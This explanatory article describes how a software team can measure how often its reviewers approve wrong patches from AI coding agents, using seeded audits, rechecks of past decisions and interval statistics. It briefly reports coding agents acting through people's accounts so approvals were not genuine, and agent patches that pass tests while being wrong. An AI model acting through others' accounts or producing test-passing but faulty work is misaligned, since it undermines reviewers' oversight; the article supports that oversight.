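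A team can usually look up the share of patches its reviewers accept, how long patches take to merge and how many it reverts, but all three can be misleading measures of wrong approvals.

Suppose two teams each receive 100 patches, 30 of them wrong. The first approves 6 wrong patches and 63 correct ones, and the second approves 27 wrong and 42 correct. Both approve 69% of their patches, but 9% of the first team's approved patches are wrong, compared with 39% of the second's.

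Average time to merge combines patches that someone read with patches that nobody read, so it falls when reviewers get faster but also when more patches skip review. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that change both a program and its deployment setup. Those with a visible review waited about 16 to 50 hours, while 43 to 56% were merged without any human inspection. Researchers use such measures too. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a study of agents' security-related pull requests, treats merge outcomes and waiting times as "conservative proxies for reviewer scrutiny".

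Reverts alone miss the bad changes that developers repaired with another change, and those that nobody has noticed.

### Who has tested reviewers this way

Airports measure how often security officers miss weapons. Software inserts X-ray images of weapons into the pictures of real passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such insertions, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The officers knew about the monitoring, and the software planted an item in 2.9% of bags. An officer's score still predicted the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

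Most planted-defect results in software come from laboratory experiments. In one by Tufano and colleagues, the median developer found half of the planted defects.

In the best-known test of reviewers at work, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux kernel developers in August 2020, using false identities and without asking anyone's consent. A timeline quoted in Kees Cook's *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) lists five such emails, which is too few to estimate a false acceptance rate well. Even if each email had held a different flawed patch and the reviewers had caught them all, the results would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 0 to 43%.

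The test took the kernel's developers far more work than reading five emails. In April 2021 the developer who oversees the kernel's stable releases banned the whole University of Minnesota, and the community re-reviewed 435 of its commits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) notes that the official report thanks 85 developers for that work. The university apologised for the "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

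*Vulnerability testing of patch review processes in FOSS* (2021), a blog post written during the dispute, proposed a better way to test reviewers of free and open-source software. The project announces the test well in advance, and a trusted person lists the bad patches before anyone submits them and stops any approved ones from being merged. The procedure below follows this outline, but its details are inferences from other studies, and nobody seems to have published results from an audit like it.

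### Choosing the patches

To measure wrong approvals, a team should mix correct patches with overfitting ones that its own agents wrote, because a planted typo mostly tests whether reviewers read the diff at all. Both the correct and the overfitting patches must pass the project's tests.

One source of wrong patches for an audit is the team's own history, which contains agent patches that reviewers merged and someone later had to repair, and others that reviewers rejected for faulty behaviour. The audit needs both kinds, because using only the rejected patches will probably make the false acceptance rate look too low, and using only the merged ones will make it look too high.

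Old patches often no longer fit the current code. METR avoided this problem by uploading patches to a private copy of each project as it was at the time. This also kept the patches out of the main code, but the reviewers lost their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old fixes.

The team can get seeds that fit the current code by having its agent attempt an open bug several times. Someone writes held-out tests from the bug report and runs them on every attempt that passes the project's own tests. An attempt that fails any held-out test is a candidate wrong seed, and one that passes them all is a candidate correct seed.

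Someone then has to confirm each label. To confirm that a seeded patch is wrong, they need a specific input, the expected result, the actual result, and the requirement that the actual result violates. Shen and colleagues had to change 11 of their 90 labels even after running both sets of tests three times on every patch.

The team should do this recheck for every seed before the audit. If it checks only the seeds where a reviewer disagreed with the label, every correction will make the reviewers look better.

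Correct and wrong seeded patches should come from the same agents and be of similar size, so that reviewers can't tell them apart by style or size. Seeding only one patch per bug keeps reviewers from seeing two versions of the same fix.

### Running the audit

A coordinator who doesn't review patches during the audit records each seed's identifier, label and evidence before submitting it. The seeds then go through the same tests and AI review as any other patch, because skipping those checks could exaggerate the real risk of wrong approvals. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) makes this one of its criticisms of rules that require companies to switch off their email defences for fake phishing attacks.

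The coordinator adds a few seeds a week and assigns them like other patches. To keep seeds out of the main code, the project can require a final automatic check that never finishes for a seed. Requiring it for every patch avoids giving the seeds away. The coordinator should first test the check on a harmless change, and be ready to revert a seed that gets through. Once the reviewer has decided, the coordinator closes the seed and, if the bug is still open, submits a correct patch.

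METR's review form is a good model for what to record. Reviewers recorded their verdict, the main reason for any rejection, how long the review took, their confidence from 1 to 10, and how close the patch was to being mergeable.

The reason for a rejection matters because a reviewer can reject a wrong patch without noticing what is wrong with it. Shen and colleagues examined 205 rejections of wrong patches by AI reviewers. The reviewers named the defect that the tests had exposed in 146 cases, partly named it in 23, and named something else in 36, though some of those 36 may have identified a different real defect. The team should therefore count how many wrong seeded patches reviewers rejected and, separately, how many of those patches had their defect named.

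A team that plants correct patches among those under review, to measure how often reviewers mistake them for wrong ones, should count rejections for style separately. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, but rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Many of the rejections were apparently about finishing touches.

The coordinator should also confirm that a person gave the verdict. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where coding agents acted through people's accounts, so a recorded approval didn't necessarily come from the person named.

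### What to tell the reviewers

Reviewers should know an audit is running, but not which patches are seeds. The blog post argues that telling them doesn't invalidate the test, since reviewers know bad changes can arrive at any time, and any extra care is welcome. The airport results support this, though the warning probably makes the measured rate somewhat better than usual.

Planting wrong patches can also change how carefully reviewers look. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and airports plant images of threats partly to counter this. If 5% of a team's patches are normally wrong and planted ones raise that to 15%, reviewers may catch a larger share of them than usual. Planting only a few at a time keeps this effect small.

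Google is required to run surprise phishing tests on its staff but argues for announced drills instead. It says surprise tests make employees feel tricked and lose trust in the security team, and blame individuals for failures of the system. An announced drill can train people but can't measure what they miss, so a seeded audit has to leave its planted patches unmarked. It can still avoid blaming individual reviewers for the ones they approve.

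The announcement should give the dates, the coordinator's name and the rough number of seeds. It should also promise that no seed will reach users, that time spent reviewing seeds counts as normal work and that managers will see only the team's combined results. The reviewer should learn about each seed soon after giving a verdict, along with the input that makes it fail. Reviewers will talk about the seeds, so the team shouldn't use one again after revealing it.

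The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar test for people who check AI decisions about individuals. One option in its *Human review* is "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

### What 20 wrong patches can show

Suppose the audit contains 20 wrong and 20 correct seeded patches, and reviewers approve 6 of the wrong ones and reject 3 of the correct ones. The false acceptance rate is 6/20, or 30%, and the false rejection rate is 3/20, or 15%.

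Twenty is a small sample, so the true rates could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For a measured rate *p* from *n* patches, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 20, this is (0.396 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 15% to 52%. The false rejection rate could be anywhere from 5% to 36%. If reviewers had caught all 20 wrong seeds, the interval would run from 0 to 16%, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that they rarely miss anything.

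If 30% of incoming patches are wrong, the earlier formula with these rates implies that about 13% of approved patches are wrong. The uncertainty in the false acceptance rate alone means the share could be between 7% and 21%.

The team needs both error rates because a reviewer who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. Youden's J combines the two rates by subtracting both from 1. A reviewer who rejects everything scores 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, and so does one who approves everything or tosses a coin. The team in the example scores 1 − 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.55. J weights the two errors equally, so Shen and colleagues recommend that future studies choose a heavier weight for missed wrong patches before seeing the results.

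It takes many more seeds to show that a change in the review process has worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each round needs about

7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

wrong patches.

| Rate before | Rate after | Wrong patches in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 30% | 15% | 118 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |

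Detecting a fall in the wrong-approval rate from 30% to 15% takes 236 seeds before the change and 236 after it, half of them correct. At two seeds a week, that takes four and a half years. With only 20 wrong seeds in each round, a drop from 6 approvals to 3 gives a p-value of 0.45 on Fisher's exact test.

You need fewer patches to compare two review processes if both review the same ones. Shen and colleagues gave the same 55 wrong patches to Claude Opus 5.5 at low and at high effort. High effort caught 13 that low effort missed, and low effort caught 1 that high effort missed (p < 0.001). If each setting had caught the same number from a separate set of 55 patches, the p-value would have been about 0.02. Pairing helps because some patches are much harder to judge than others. In that study, differences between patches explained 56% of the variation in what the AI reviewers caught, and the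 choice of model and effort explained 5%.

A person who has reviewed a patch will remember it, so the team would have to give each patch to two randomly chosen reviewers, one using the old process and one using the new. Testing both processes on the same patches will improve precision less than it does with AI reviewers, because people also differ from one another.

Twenty wrong seeds are also far too few to rank individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that it takes about 100 planted images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflects real differences between people. Their formula gives a reliability of about 0.32 for 20 images. They cite advice to aim for at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone. Reaching those levels would take roughly 170 and 390 images. The numbers for patches may differ,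 but few reviewers will ever see 100 wrong seeds.

### Checking past decisions again

A team can test a random sample of already reviewed patches with new held-out tests, without planting any wrong patches. The sample must include rejected patches to show how often reviewers approve a wrong patch, because approved patches alone show only what share of them is wrong.

Suppose reviewers approved 400 agent patches in six months and rejected 100. The team checks 50 of each and finds 5 wrong among the approved patches and 30 wrong among the rejected ones. That suggests about 40 wrong patches among the 400 approved and 60 among the 100 rejected, so reviewers approved about 40 of 100 wrong patches, a false acceptance rate of 40%. They also rejected about 40 of 400 correct patches, or 10%. The Wilson interval for 5 in 50 is 4% to 21%, so the false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 22% to 59%,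 even before accounting for uncertainty in the rejected sample.

The people checking shouldn't know the original verdicts. Besides running the new tests on the old code, they should confirm that a patch known to be correct passes them, as *Helpful or Harmful?* does. In that paper's pilot with eight doctoral students, the two fixes that worked normally but left the security flaw open came from people working without AI. Eight students are far too few to compare the two groups, but the result is a reason to include human-written patches in the sample.

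Starting from known defects and checking whether review caught them takes less work. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes a study of Chromium OS by Paul and colleagues, who compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviews were more likely to catch the defect if they were longer and less likely if they covered more directories. These counts don't give a miss rate because they exclude defects that nobody has found yet.

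| | Seeded audit | Checking past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | About 20 hours of reviewing for 40 seeds at 30 minutes each, plus finding and checking the seeds | 50 hours or more for 100 patches, at half an hour each for held-out tests |
| Main blind spot | Kinds of mistake that none of the seeds contains | Mistakes that the new tests miss too |
| Likely error | Rate too low if reviewers are more careful during the audit, and off either way if the seeds are unusually easy or hard | Rate too low if the checker makes the same wrong assumptions as the reviewer |
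| Effect on other work | Takes time from real reviews | Finds faults in code that people are using |

The hours are rough guesses. A team that has never measured its reviewers should probably start by checking past decisions, because this needs no planted patches and every wrong merged patch it finds is a real bug to fix. The team can then use those patches, along with wrong ones that reviewers rejected, as realistic seeds in a seeded audit.
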